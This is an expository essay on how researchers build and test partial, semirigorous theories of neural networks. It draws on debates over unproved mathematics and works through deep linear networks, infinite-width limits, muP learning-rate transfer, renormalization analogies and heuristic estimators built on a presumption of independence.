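# Building and Testing Partial, Semirigorous Theories of Neural Networks

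## What a partial, semirigorous theory is

A partial, semirigorous theory of a neural network is a mathematical account of some of the network's properties. It is partial because it describes only those properties, and only under stated conditions. It is semirigorous because the theorist derives it by explicit steps, some of which rely on stated but unproved assumptions that researchers check by numerical experiment. No complete theory of neural networks exists. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a unified "learning mechanics" is coming, but they concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. Many partial theories exist, but their quality varies widely, and it takes some care to recognize the good ones.

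### Networks and training

A neural network is a function that contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Take a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the input is a list $x$ of 784 numbers. From these the network computes 100 intermediate numbers,

$$h = \phi(W_1 x + b_1),$$

where $W_1$ is a table of 100 × 784 weights, $b_1$ adds a constant to each sum, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, here one that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. The entries of $h$ are activations, and each position in the list is a hidden neuron. A second layer, $W_2 h + b_2$, turns the activations into ten scores, one for each digit, and the highest score is the network's answer. With the constants included, this toy has 79,510 weights. Large networks stack many such layers and have millions of weights or even trillions,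 as Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start at random values, and training improves them by reference to a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of labelled examples, the training data. A common choice converts the ten scores into probabilities and averages $-\log p$ over the images, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. A network that spreads its bets evenly over ten digits has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and one that is always certain and right has a loss of 0. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, again and again:

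$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of a step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training starts. A network with enough weights can reach a low loss on the training data by memorising the examples, so researchers also measure the loss on test data that they keep out of training.

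### Four kinds of claim

People who study networks make claims of very different standing in much the same tone of voice.

If a theorem's hypotheses hold, its conclusion is certain, but the theorem guarantees nothing more. For example, mathematicians have proved that sufficiently large networks can approximate broad classes of functions. This means that good weights exist, but it doesn't establish whether gradient descent will find them.

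A derivation can rest on assumptions that are stated but not proved, with everything after them following by ordinary mathematics. For example, a theorist might assume that the weights are statistically independent. This is exactly true at random initialization, but training makes the weights depend on one another, so the assumption then holds only approximately or fails. If an experiment contradicts the prediction, the reader knows to check the assumptions.

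A fitted regularity is derived directly from data. The best-known examples are scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's loss to its size or to the amount of data or computation used to train it. Nguyen counts them among the few tools in the field that extrapolate over many orders of magnitude, and adds that researchers continue to revise their exact form. A fit alone doesn't explain why the pattern holds, so it gives no way to predict where the pattern will stop.

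Researchers also propose explanations after the fact, when they see a network do something and think of a mechanism that would produce it. Nguyen observes that several plausible explanations may account for the same behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them post hoc, with no validation in advance. Such an explanation may be true, but the behaviour that prompted it cannot also be used to test it.

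A formula can move from one of these kinds to another, as the ideal gas law did. In the seventeenth century, Robert Boyle found that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant if the temperature does. That was a fitted regularity, and Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of physics. Later physicists derived the fuller law, $PV = nRT$, by treating molecules as moving points that never attract one another. A molecule of mass $m$ that bounces at speed $v$ between two walls a distance $d$ apart strikes one of them every $2d/v$ seconds. Each strike delivers a momentum of $2mv$, so the average force on that wall is $mv^2/d$. Summing this force over $N$ molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives $PV = N m \langle v^2 \rangle$, where the brackets mean an average. If temperature is proportional to $m \langle v^2 \rangle$, the gas law follows.

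Both assumptions about molecules are false, since real molecules take up room and attract each other. The law still works when the molecules are far apart. For air at room temperature, its error is well under one per cent at ordinary pressure and around thirty per cent at five hundred times that pressure. The derivation shows why the error grows, because its assumptions leave out the effects of crowding. The law also doesn't predict whether a gas burns or poisons people. Engineers still rely on it because they know its regime, the range of conditions in which its assumptions hold well enough.

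### The quarrel over unproved mathematics

The word "semi-rigorous" comes from a dispute in pure mathematics. Zeilberger (1993), in *Theorems for a Price*, predicted that mathematicians would stop paying for certainty they did not need. His evidence came from identities, which are statements that two formulas are always equal. He and Herbert Wilf had developed a method that reduces any identity in a wide class to the question of whether a certain finite system of linear equations has a solution. A computer may need a very long time to answer this when the coefficients are symbols, but it answers quickly when particular numbers replace them. The system has more equations than unknowns, and a random system like that almost never has a solution, so if this one is solvable for several choices of numbers, the identity is very probably true.

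Zeilberger imagined an abstract from about the year 2100 that would report that the Goldbach conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true with probability above 0.99999, and that its complete truth could be determined for ten billion dollars. Every such theorem would have a price, and a theorem deduced from two others, priced at $p$ and $q$, would cost $p + q$. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) identifies error amplification as a practical problem with publishing such probabilities. For example, a conclusion that depends on twenty independent steps, each 97 per cent certain, is only about 54 per cent certain.

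George Andrews, who worked on the same identities and valued the method, thought the forecast that proof would become obsolete had no support. To be persuaded, he wanted to see identities that a computer had discovered, that mattered to mathematics outside the hunt for identities, and that were too complicated for Zeilberger's own algorithm to prove. He also feared that the forecast would encourage people who wanted to play down proof in schools.

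*Curing the Andrews Syndrome* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 1996; Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer) describes what happened next. In 1994 Andrews unrolled fourteen taped-together transparencies across a lecture-room floor. They contained the program's proof of a special case of an identity that it could not prove in full because of a typing error in the code. By the time Zeilberger found the error, Andrews had devised his own method, which proved the identity and led him to nineteen new ones. The repaired program ran out of memory on eighteen of the twenty. Zeilberger then wrote a new program with a setting called Certainty. At 1 it runs enough cases for a complete proof, which took about a week for an identity; at 0.1 it gives near-certainty very fast. He ran one identity in full to show it was possible and offered to do the rest for 300 dollars each. The quick checks were sound, but Andrews found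 the nineteen new identities only because he had looked for a proof.

The word "semi-rigorous" needs a broader meaning for neural networks than it has in Zeilberger's cases, where a complete proof is possible and only the expense stands in the way. For example, *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (2008) reduces a conjecture about counting to a finite calculation but leaves the calculation undone, and its full title includes the words "modulo a finite amount of routine calculations". By contrast, the assumptions in a typical theory of neural networks may be false or only approximately true, and no known computation would determine whether they hold.

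*Theoretical mathematics*, by Jaffe and Quinn, appeared in the same year as Zeilberger's article and discussed the harm that unproved work can do. Physicists had begun to supply mathematics with brilliant conjectures and loose arguments, and some mathematicians were imitating them. Jaffe and Quinn argued that proof plays the role in mathematics that experiment plays in natural science, because it makes claims reliable and the search for it turns up new facts. They blamed weak standards for the collapse of the Italian school of algebraic geometry after a generation of brilliant speculation. They also said that work in an area can stop when somebody claims a theorem after only sketching a proof, since mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result and nobody else has much reason to complete the proof.

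Jaffe and Quinn's remedy was to label unproved work as such. Authors should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", and should flag the work's status in the title. Critics objected that the practice needed no new discipline, and one contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* remarked that it already existed as applied mathematics. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn narrowed the proposal, saying they had not addressed it to physicists doing physics, where a looser style might be entirely appropriate.

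William Thurston, whose work Jaffe and Quinn had listed among their cautionary tales, disagreed with them about what proof is for. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are one means to it. When a massive computation settled the four-colour theorem (four colours suffice for any map), he thought the controversy came more from people wanting to know why the theorem held than from doubts about the result. In a harsher example from his own early career, he proved a string of strong theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but his papers were so hard to follow that within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He rejected a split between people who speculate and people who prove, but he said explicitly that he did not want weaker standards of proof.

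Both views are useful to a neural network theorist. Labels that mark which claims are proven keep later readers from unknowingly relying on ones that aren't. Thurston's point is that a reader can know the status of every line and still not see why the result holds, or what would happen if one assumption changed.

There is a similar dispute in deep learning, the study and use of many-layered networks. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), distinguishes "math-like" from "physics-like" theory. Math-like theory aims to prove guarantees, such as the convergence of gradient descent, under well-defined assumptions. Its weakness is that these assumptions differ from practice. For example, many proofs assume that training runs to completion, but engineers often stop it early. Physics-like theory builds approximate models that explain and predict what networks do, giving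 up rigour to stay close to experiment.

Ren leans towards the second, mainly because it is faster. His case study is the tuning of language models after their initial training. The older algorithms for this came with strong guarantees. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular successor, matches one of them only in an ideal setting, and during 2024 and 2025 researchers published more than a dozen other variants that departed from the original assumptions and still worked. Theorists cannot write proofs fast enough to keep up. Still, "physics-like" describes a theory's style and not the strength of its evidence, since the term can fit both a careful derivation and a loose story.

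### Guesswork, and how to label an argument

A simple test does grade it. Suppose the claim were false: would the evidence have looked any different? If not, the claim is guesswork, however many experiments accompany it. In terms of probability, what counts is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})},$$

and a ratio of 1 leaves the claim where it stood before.

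Zeilberger's checks provide strong evidence because the mathematics determines what a false claim would look like. Suppose the claim is that a polynomial in one variable, of degree at most 100, is zero everywhere. If the claim is false, the polynomial has at most 100 roots, so a whole number drawn at random from the first million is a root with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The chance that three independent draws all give zero is then at most one in a trillion. Theories of neural networks seldom have this advantage, so a theorist has to specify how the theory might be false before a test of it means anything.

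Fitted patterns also need a safeguard. *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015) answers Wittgenstein's objection that one can continue a sequence arbitrarily and then invent a law to justify it. It proposes deciding in advance what form the law may take, guessing the law from, say, half of the known values, and checking it on the rest. Test data serve the same purpose for a network. The safeguard weakens if a researcher tries a hundred formulas on the reserved half and reports the one that fits.

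The test is easiest to apply one step at a time, which requires marking each step as proved, assumed, measured or conjectured. This extends Jaffe and Quinn's labelling to the steps of a single argument. Suppose an engineer wants to shrink the digit network described earlier. For each of its ten scores, she sets the 25 smallest of the 100 incoming weights to zero. None of the deleted weights is larger than 0.02 in absolute value, and the activations lie between 0 and 1. She argues as follows.

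| Step | Mark |
|---|---|
| 1. The deletion moves each score by at most 25 × 0.02 = 0.5. | Proved |
| 2. On 97 per cent of the test images the winning score leads the runner-up by more than 1. | Measured |
| 3. The signs of the deleted weights are as unrelated as coin tosses, so their effects largely cancel, and a typical score moves by about 0.02 × √25 = 0.1 or less. | Assumed |
| 4. In a network with 10,000 hidden neurons and weights a tenth of the size, deleting the smallest quarter does equally little harm. | Conjectured |

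When she runs the shrunken network, its accuracy hardly changes. Steps 1 and 2 guarantee this result even if the effects do not cancel, so she is wrong to take it as support for step 3. In the worst case, the leading score would fall by 0.5 and the runner-up would rise by 0.5, which narrows the gap by 1, and on 97 per cent of the images the gap is wider than that. Step 3 is so far guesswork, and step 4 depends on it entirely. In the wide network she would delete 2,500 weights of up to 0.002 each, so the guaranteed bound on the shift in each score grows to 5, while cancellation would keep the typical shift near 0.1.

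The better experiment is to record how far each score moved, which takes seconds. With cancellation, the typical shift should be 0.1 or less. If the signs mostly agreed, it would be several times larger. A shift of 0.1 or less would let her change the mark on step 3 to "measured", but only for the small network.

### Why networks suit this kind of theory, and why they resist it

That experiment was easy to run because nothing in a network is hidden. Simon and colleagues point out that the designers write down the architecture, the loss and the update rule, and that anyone running the training can record every weight, activation and gradient. An astronomer has to infer the equations of motion from observations, but a network's are in its code. Nguyen adds that a physicist's model is distinct from the material object it describes, whereas a network is itself a mathematical object, so a mismatch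 between the mathematics and the object cannot explain a failed prediction. An unproved assumption about a network is therefore unusually easy to check, at least at sizes that a researcher has the compute to run.

The obstacle is complexity. The weights all interact through the loss, the equations are nonlinear, and the outcome depends subtly on the hyperparameters. Nguyen notes that researchers also often cannot tell whether to attribute a behaviour to single neurons, to interactions between layers, to the course of training or to the data. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, an essay from an AI safety forum, raises the deeper worry that nature may be open to mathematical description in a way that a large trained network is not.

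The history of physics offers some reassurance about that worry, though only by analogy. *Alignment is not all you need* recounts that from 1900 to 1925, physicists worked with a patchwork theory of allowed and forbidden orbits that everyone admitted made no sense but that roughly agreed with experiment. Heisenberg built quantum mechanics out of it. The essay also warns that people who develop such stopgap theories tend to become attached to the idea that these theories are exactly correct, and to resist the better theory when it arrives.

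Physicists also had simpler material. A few numbers describe a gas in a closed box well, whereas a network's behaviour depends on a mass of text or images. Researchers can inspect every training example, but as Simon and colleagues point out, the distribution from which the examples came has still defied simple characterisation. Many derivations replace that distribution with something tractable, such as random numbers from a bell curve, and this substitution deserves the mark "assumed" as much as any assumption about the weights does.

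## Choosing a simplified model or limit

Besides replacing real data with random numbers, a theorist can remove the nonlinear function $\phi$, make the layers infinitely wide, or shrink the learning rate until the weights change smoothly during training. Each simplification makes the equations easier but removes some behaviour, so she has to choose simplifications that keep whatever produces the behaviour she wants to predict. She can often test her choice before doing any mathematics by training the simplified network and checking whether that behaviour still appears.

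### A linear network that learns in stages

In many simulations the loss hardly moves for a long time and then drops suddenly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found the same plateaus and drops in networks with linear neurons, so nonlinear neurons are not needed to produce them.

A two-layer linear network computes $y = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the second layer doesn't expand the set of functions the network can compute. But training adjusts $W_1$ and $W_2$ separately, and the gradient for each depends on the other, so the learning dynamics are nonlinear even though the output is linear in $x$.

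To solve the equations, they assumed a squared-error loss, a learning rate small enough to treat time as continuous, and whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The singular value decomposition then splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two are correlated. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

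They also chose starting weights for which the modes do not interfere. Each mode then has one number $a$ for its weight into the hidden layer and one number $b$ for its weight out, and these change as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab),$$

with time in units of one over the learning rate. The product $u = ab$ is the amount of the mode that the network has learned. If $a$ and $b$ start equal they stay equal, so

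$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u) = 2u(s - u).$$

Integrating from a starting value $u_0$ to $s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/u_0 - 1)}{2s}.$$

With $u_0 = 0.01$, this is about 0.75 for a mode of strength 4 and about 2.30 for a mode of strength 1. At time 0.75, the weaker mode has reached only 0.04.

A one-layer linear network under the same assumptions obeys $du/dt = s - u$. Starting from zero, it learns half of every mode by $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, regardless of the mode's strength, with no plateau. The plateau and the strongest-first order therefore both come from multiplying two layers of weights. In the two-layer network, the growth rate of $u$ is proportional to $u$ while $u$ is small, so a smaller initial value makes the plateau longer. For $s = 1$, starting at $u = 10^{-6}$ delays the halfway point to about $t =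 6.9$, while the rise from 10 to 90 per cent still takes only 2.2.

Real training does not start from such convenient weights, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations. Their task had 32 inputs, each with a 1,000-number output generated from a branching tree. A linear network with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly well, as did a network with nonlinear neurons. The nonlinearity and competition between modes both delayed learning somewhat. They warned that the nonlinear network's match to the formula probably depends on the problem.

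The model thus reproduces plateaus, sudden drops and learning in order of strength. According to *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also qualitatively capture much of how infants' concepts develop, with coarse distinctions splitting into finer ones. However, a linear network cannot represent any nonlinear relation, even one as simple as whether exactly one of two switches is on. The model therefore cannot explain which nonlinear features a network learns. This version also has no finite step size, so it omits the instabilities that large steps cause.

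### Two infinite-width limits

Another way to simplify a network is to let the number of hidden neurons, $n$, go to infinity, so that averages over neurons replace the details of each one. The outcome depends on how the theorist scales the weights as $n$ grows. Take a network with one hidden layer and output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, \phi(w_i \cdot x),$$

where the weights start as random numbers of order one. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ stops the sum from growing with $n$. It also makes the gradient of $f$ with respect to each weight about $1/\sqrt n$, so training moves each weight by about that much. Together these moves change the output by $n \times 1/\sqrt n \times 1/\sqrt n = 1$. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about one part in a hundred, and so do the hidden activations.

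In the limit the activations do not move at all, and the network becomes linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

Training such a model on squared error is kernel regression, a solved problem in statistics. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, which measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$.

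If we replace $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$ and multiply the learning rate by $n$, each gradient is about $1/n$, each weight moves by about $n \times 1/n = 1$, and the output changes by $n \times 1/n \times 1 = 1$ as before. In this limit, called the feature-learning limit, the hidden activations change by an amount that does not shrink with width.

The kernel limit has theorems and accurate formulas for test error, but it describes the wrong regime for most practical training. Simon and colleagues note that it often overestimates how many examples a network needs, because real networks adapt their internal features to the task and a kernel model cannot. The theorems are correct, but they assume a scaling that removes this adaptation. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron one. When the larger network's output is multiplied by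 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the directions that matter. When the output is multiplied by 30, the weights barely move but the loss still drops, so a falling loss would not reveal that a theorist had chosen the wrong limit. The kernel limit may suit other questions, such as how fine-tuning a language model works, because some evidence suggests that fine-tuning stays close to the linear regime.

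### Tuning a large network on a small one

Engineers normally have to retune the learning rate when they enlarge a network, which is impractical for the largest networks. If the right scaling makes training behave similarly at every large width, the best learning rate should also stop changing with width, and engineers could find it on a small proxy network. The maximal update parameterization (μP) extends the feature-learning scaling to networks of any depth. It scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate by powers of the width, so that training changes every layer's activations by a similar amount at any width.

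Yang and colleagues, in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), tested this on image classifiers 256 to 8,192 neurons wide. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the standard parameterization but stayed the same under μP. They then used proxies to tune a translation model, BERT-large (Google's text-analysis model) and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

| Target network | Proxy | Tuning cost | Result | Comparison |
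|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million weights | 4 million | Same as 5 direct trials | Median BLEU (translation quality) 35.33 | 35.00 with direct tuning |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | One full BERT-large training run | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7 per cent of the training run | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with original settings |

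The translation experiment is the best controlled. Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same computing budget, enough for 5 trials on the full model or 64 on the proxy, and repeated each search 25 times. Tuning by proxy mainly made bad outcomes rarer. Its 25th-percentile score was 35.27, compared with 33.62 for direct tuning. Training diverged when they copied settings from the proxy without μP.

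The GPT-3 comparison is weaker, as Yang and colleagues disclosed. Their rerun with the original settings mistakenly used a different form of attention, the mechanism by which these models relate words to one another, and it also ran at lower numerical precision. Either may account for some of the 0.05 difference in loss. Researchers have since studied μP on transformers (the architecture behind most language models) with up to 10 billion weights, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

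These results go beyond what the limit guarantees. As width grows, the best learning rate and the loss both converge. Tuning by proxy is useful only if the best learning rate nearly converges at a width where the loss is still far from its limit, since otherwise the small network would do about as well as the large one. Yang and colleagues called the earlier convergence of the learning rate a theoretical puzzle and left it open.

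### Why transfer works at finite width

Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, may be a quantity that settles early. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, trained image networks of several widths. Under μP, the sharpness curves nearly coincided throughout training while the loss curves drifted apart. Under the kernel scaling, sharpness fell with width and the learning rate did not transfer. This correlation across scalings doesn't establish that sharpness determines the best learning rate.

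Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when hyperparameter transfer is more efficient than direct tuning. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of that error. Suppose that at width $n$ the best loss differs from its infinite-width limit by about $n^{-\alpha}$, and the best learning rate differs from its limit by about $n^{-\beta}$. The extra loss from using the learning rate found at width $n$ in a much larger model then shrinks as $n^{-2\beta}$. For large computing budgets, tuning a smaller model and copying its learning rate beats direct tuning exactly when $2\beta > \alpha$.

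μP doesn't guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball. The best learning rate kept drifting as the network widened, and their fit gave $2\beta \approx \alpha$, which means no advantage. For language models, they conjecture that a few dominant directions in each layer's updates produce most of the fall in loss, look nearly the same at every width, and fix the best learning rate. The remaining directions improve with width but hardly depend on the learning rate. In small language models trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, a learning rate tuned at width 128 was nearly optimal at 2,048. With Muon, a newer optimizer whose progress is spread over more directions, transfer was worse, as the conjecture implies. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

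*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) covers a simpler case, linear networks of any depth with the input and output layers held fixed. It proves that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant under μP, whereas it goes to zero under the standard parameterization. But convergence alone doesn't show that $2\beta > \alpha$.

Other researchers have tested the assumptions behind μP and found that one held only early in training. The derivation assumes that a layer's updates stay aligned with its inputs, while its weights align with those inputs only weakly, as random weights would. If so, wider layers should get smaller updates relative to their weights. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured both alignments while training language models. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment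 depended on width at first, as assumed, but soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow layers needed updates of the same size relative to their weights.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, relative updates eventually settle at a size proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. When a network becomes $m$ times wider, μP divides $\eta$ by $m$, but the version of weight decay that works well in practice multiplies $\lambda$ by $m$. The product $\eta\lambda$ therefore stays the same, and so does the size at which relative updates settle, which cancels μP's correction. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could largely replace it with a longer warm-up of the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*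 (2026) also reports that transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares μP with a standard scheme that already divides every learning rate by the width. The schemes differ in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli trained models with all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from the embedding layer, the table that stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. A hidden neuron adds up $n$ inputs, so its learning rate must shrink as $n$ grows. The embedding layer only looks up a row, so shrinking its learning rate makes it learn too slowly. Both schemes reduce the hidden layers' learning rates, so this result doesn't contradict Kosson and colleagues, who questioned whether those rates should stay reduced.

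The recipe therefore has much better support than its derivation. The learning rate transfers in many settings, as μP predicted, but the derivation relies on an alignment that lasts only briefly. Engineers therefore can't rely on the derivation to predict when transfer will fail. For example, *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that nGPT, a normalized transformer, showed no transfer until researchers reparameterized it.

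### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large models. They compare a network to a differential equation solved on a grid, where a finer grid gives a smaller error. If the hypothesis is true, finite size generally worsens performance, and its only benefit is that it saves data, time, memory and computation. Falsifying the hypothesis would require showing that finite-size effects bring a general benefit that cannot be achieved any other way.

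They concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise, let alone proved it. The proposed test is also hard to carry out. If narrow networks generalized better, a defender could reply that some other adjustment would make wide ones generalize just as well, and no experiment can rule out every adjustment.

The hypothesis also doesn't specify which infinite model a network approximates. In very deep networks, theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root, and Simon and colleagues report that transformers scaled in these two ways converge to qualitatively different solutions. An infinitely wide network with a fixed dataset can fit every example perfectly, so it can't explain how loss depends on size. Theorists of scaling laws therefore let the dataset grow with the network. Even when the limit is clear, the hypothesis may be true but not useful at any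 practical width. For example, Ghosh and colleagues suspect that transfer failed on the ball task because a good solution needs exponentially many neurons.

### Why details might drop out

Physicists use renormalization as a general explanation of why a crude model can succeed. They coarse-grain the system, replacing many fine variables with fewer coarse ones, such as averages over blocks, and then rescale it. They repeat these steps and track which properties of the system persist and which fade.

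Sums of random numbers give the simplest example. If we take independent numbers with mean zero and the same distribution, add them in pairs and divide each sum by $\sqrt 2$, the variance stays the same. The skewness, which measures lopsidedness, falls by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve, falls by a factor of 2. After ten rounds, each number combines 1,024 of the originals, and only the variance still matters, because the skewness has fallen to 1/32 of its original value and the excess kurtosis to 1/1,024.

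The same arithmetic explains why theorists can usually ignore the exact distribution of a wide network's initial weights. Each neuron adds up many independent terms, so the distribution of the sum is close to a bell curve. Training makes the terms dependent, so the argument no longer applies as it stands.

For trained networks, renormalization is still mostly an analogy. Simon and colleagues use it to suggest why different networks behave alike, as when image generators of different designs turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures. They add that convergent evolution is another apt comparison, and that the similarity of two networks' internal representations depends on how it is measured. Yang and colleagues likewise describe the best learning rate as a "coarse" variable and the network's function as a fine detail. But they found this distinction by experiment, whereas a physicist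 can often calculate which details will stop mattering. Details that don't matter for typical inputs may also still matter for the worst ones.

### Agreement between false models

Even if every tractable model is false, a theorist can look for results that several of them share. Richard Levins, a population biologist, recommended this in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that no model of a complex system can be fully general, realistic and precise at once, so biologists should study a problem with several models that simplify it differently and trust the results they have in common. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. The philosopher William Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987), added that disagreement between models can reveal which assumption a result depends on.

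Deep linear networks and the kernel limit are a good pair to compare, because one drops the nonlinearity in the data and the other drops the nonlinearity in the weights. In the kernel model, the error along each eigenvector of the kernel shrinks as $e^{-\kappa t}$, where $\kappa$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The kernel model therefore learns some parts of a task before others, as the linear network does, but the order is set differently. In the linear network, the order depends on how strongly each input pattern correlates with the output. In the kernel model, it depends on $\kappa$, which is determined by the inputs and the initial network and not by the target, so the strongest correlations are not necessarily learned first.

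Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if all the models are false, their agreement may reflect an error they share. In an earlier example from biology, a series of mathematical models had implied that selection between groups of organisms has little effect, but Michael Wade pointed out in 1978 that the models shared assumptions unfavourable to it. The risk is high for neural networks, because theorists tend to choose the same convenient assumptions. The two models above both use squared error and infinitely small steps, so their agreement is not evidence about training with large steps or a different loss.

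### Checking a simplification

The easiest check is to evaluate the formula at values where the answer is already known. In the linear network, the halfway time becomes infinite as $u_0$ goes to zero. This is correct because if both layers start at zero, both gradients are zero and the weights never change. After a long time, $u$ approaches $s$, which is the best linear fit. Such tests catch many algebra mistakes, though a wrong formula can still pass them.

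The theorist should also estimate the error caused by what the model leaves out. The kernel limit ignores changes in the activations of about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 neurons and 10 per cent for 100, apart from constant factors. Such errors can grow during training. Noci and colleagues compared networks under μP with one of width 4,096 that stood in for the infinite limit. The gap in loss grew faster than training time to the power 0.6, and the gap in the kernel's largest eigenvalue grew roughly as the square of training time. Training three times as long would therefore make the eigenvalue gap about nine times as large, so an estimate made early in training can greatly understate the later error.

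Finally, she needs a prediction for a network she cannot solve, preferably one that a rival simplification contradicts. Both infinite-width limits predict a falling loss, so observing one doesn't help her choose between them. Measuring how far the hidden activations move is more useful. If she trains the same design at several widths, the movement should shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ in the kernel regime and stay about the same size in the feature-learning regime. Intermediate assumptions need testing as much as final predictions do. After years of successful transfer, μP's alignment assumption seemed sound, but Kosson and colleagues found the problem by measuring the alignment directly.

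## Estimating a network's behaviour from unproved assumptions

The engineer who pruned the digit network assumed that the signs of the deleted weights were as unrelated as coin tosses. She had no proof of this, but she also had no reason to expect a pattern. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the general form of her assumption. Under the presumption of independence, a theorist treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think they are related, and then corrects the estimate. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way informally.

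### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs, but we can easily estimate how many lie below a large number $N$. A random number below $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$. If we assume that "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, both hold with probability $1/\ln^2 N$, so there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs. For $N$ = one million, that is 5,239.

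This estimate needs correcting. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance, by a smaller factor, because when $x$ is not a multiple of 3, $x+2$ is a multiple of 3 half of the time instead of a third. Together, the corrections for all primes multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which gives 6,917. The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are prime more often than one time in $\ln N$. Adding up $1.32/\ln^2 x$ over every $x$ accounts for this and gives about 8,250.

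The presumption fails completely for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It also predicts $N/\ln^2 N$ of these pairs, but one number in each is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, as when the uncorrected argument predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 and there are four. That is a little unusual but needs no special explanation. The second is defeasibility, which means that a reason nobody has noticed yet could overturn the whole estimate. The probabilities in the argument cover only chance.

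### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. It generalizes a proof checker, which gives no answer until it receives a complete proof. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates, and its estimates should be consistent with any proof it receives. Irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change the estimate. If no argument connects $X$ and $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ should be the product of the estimates of $X$ and $Y$. They knew of no estimator with all these properties.

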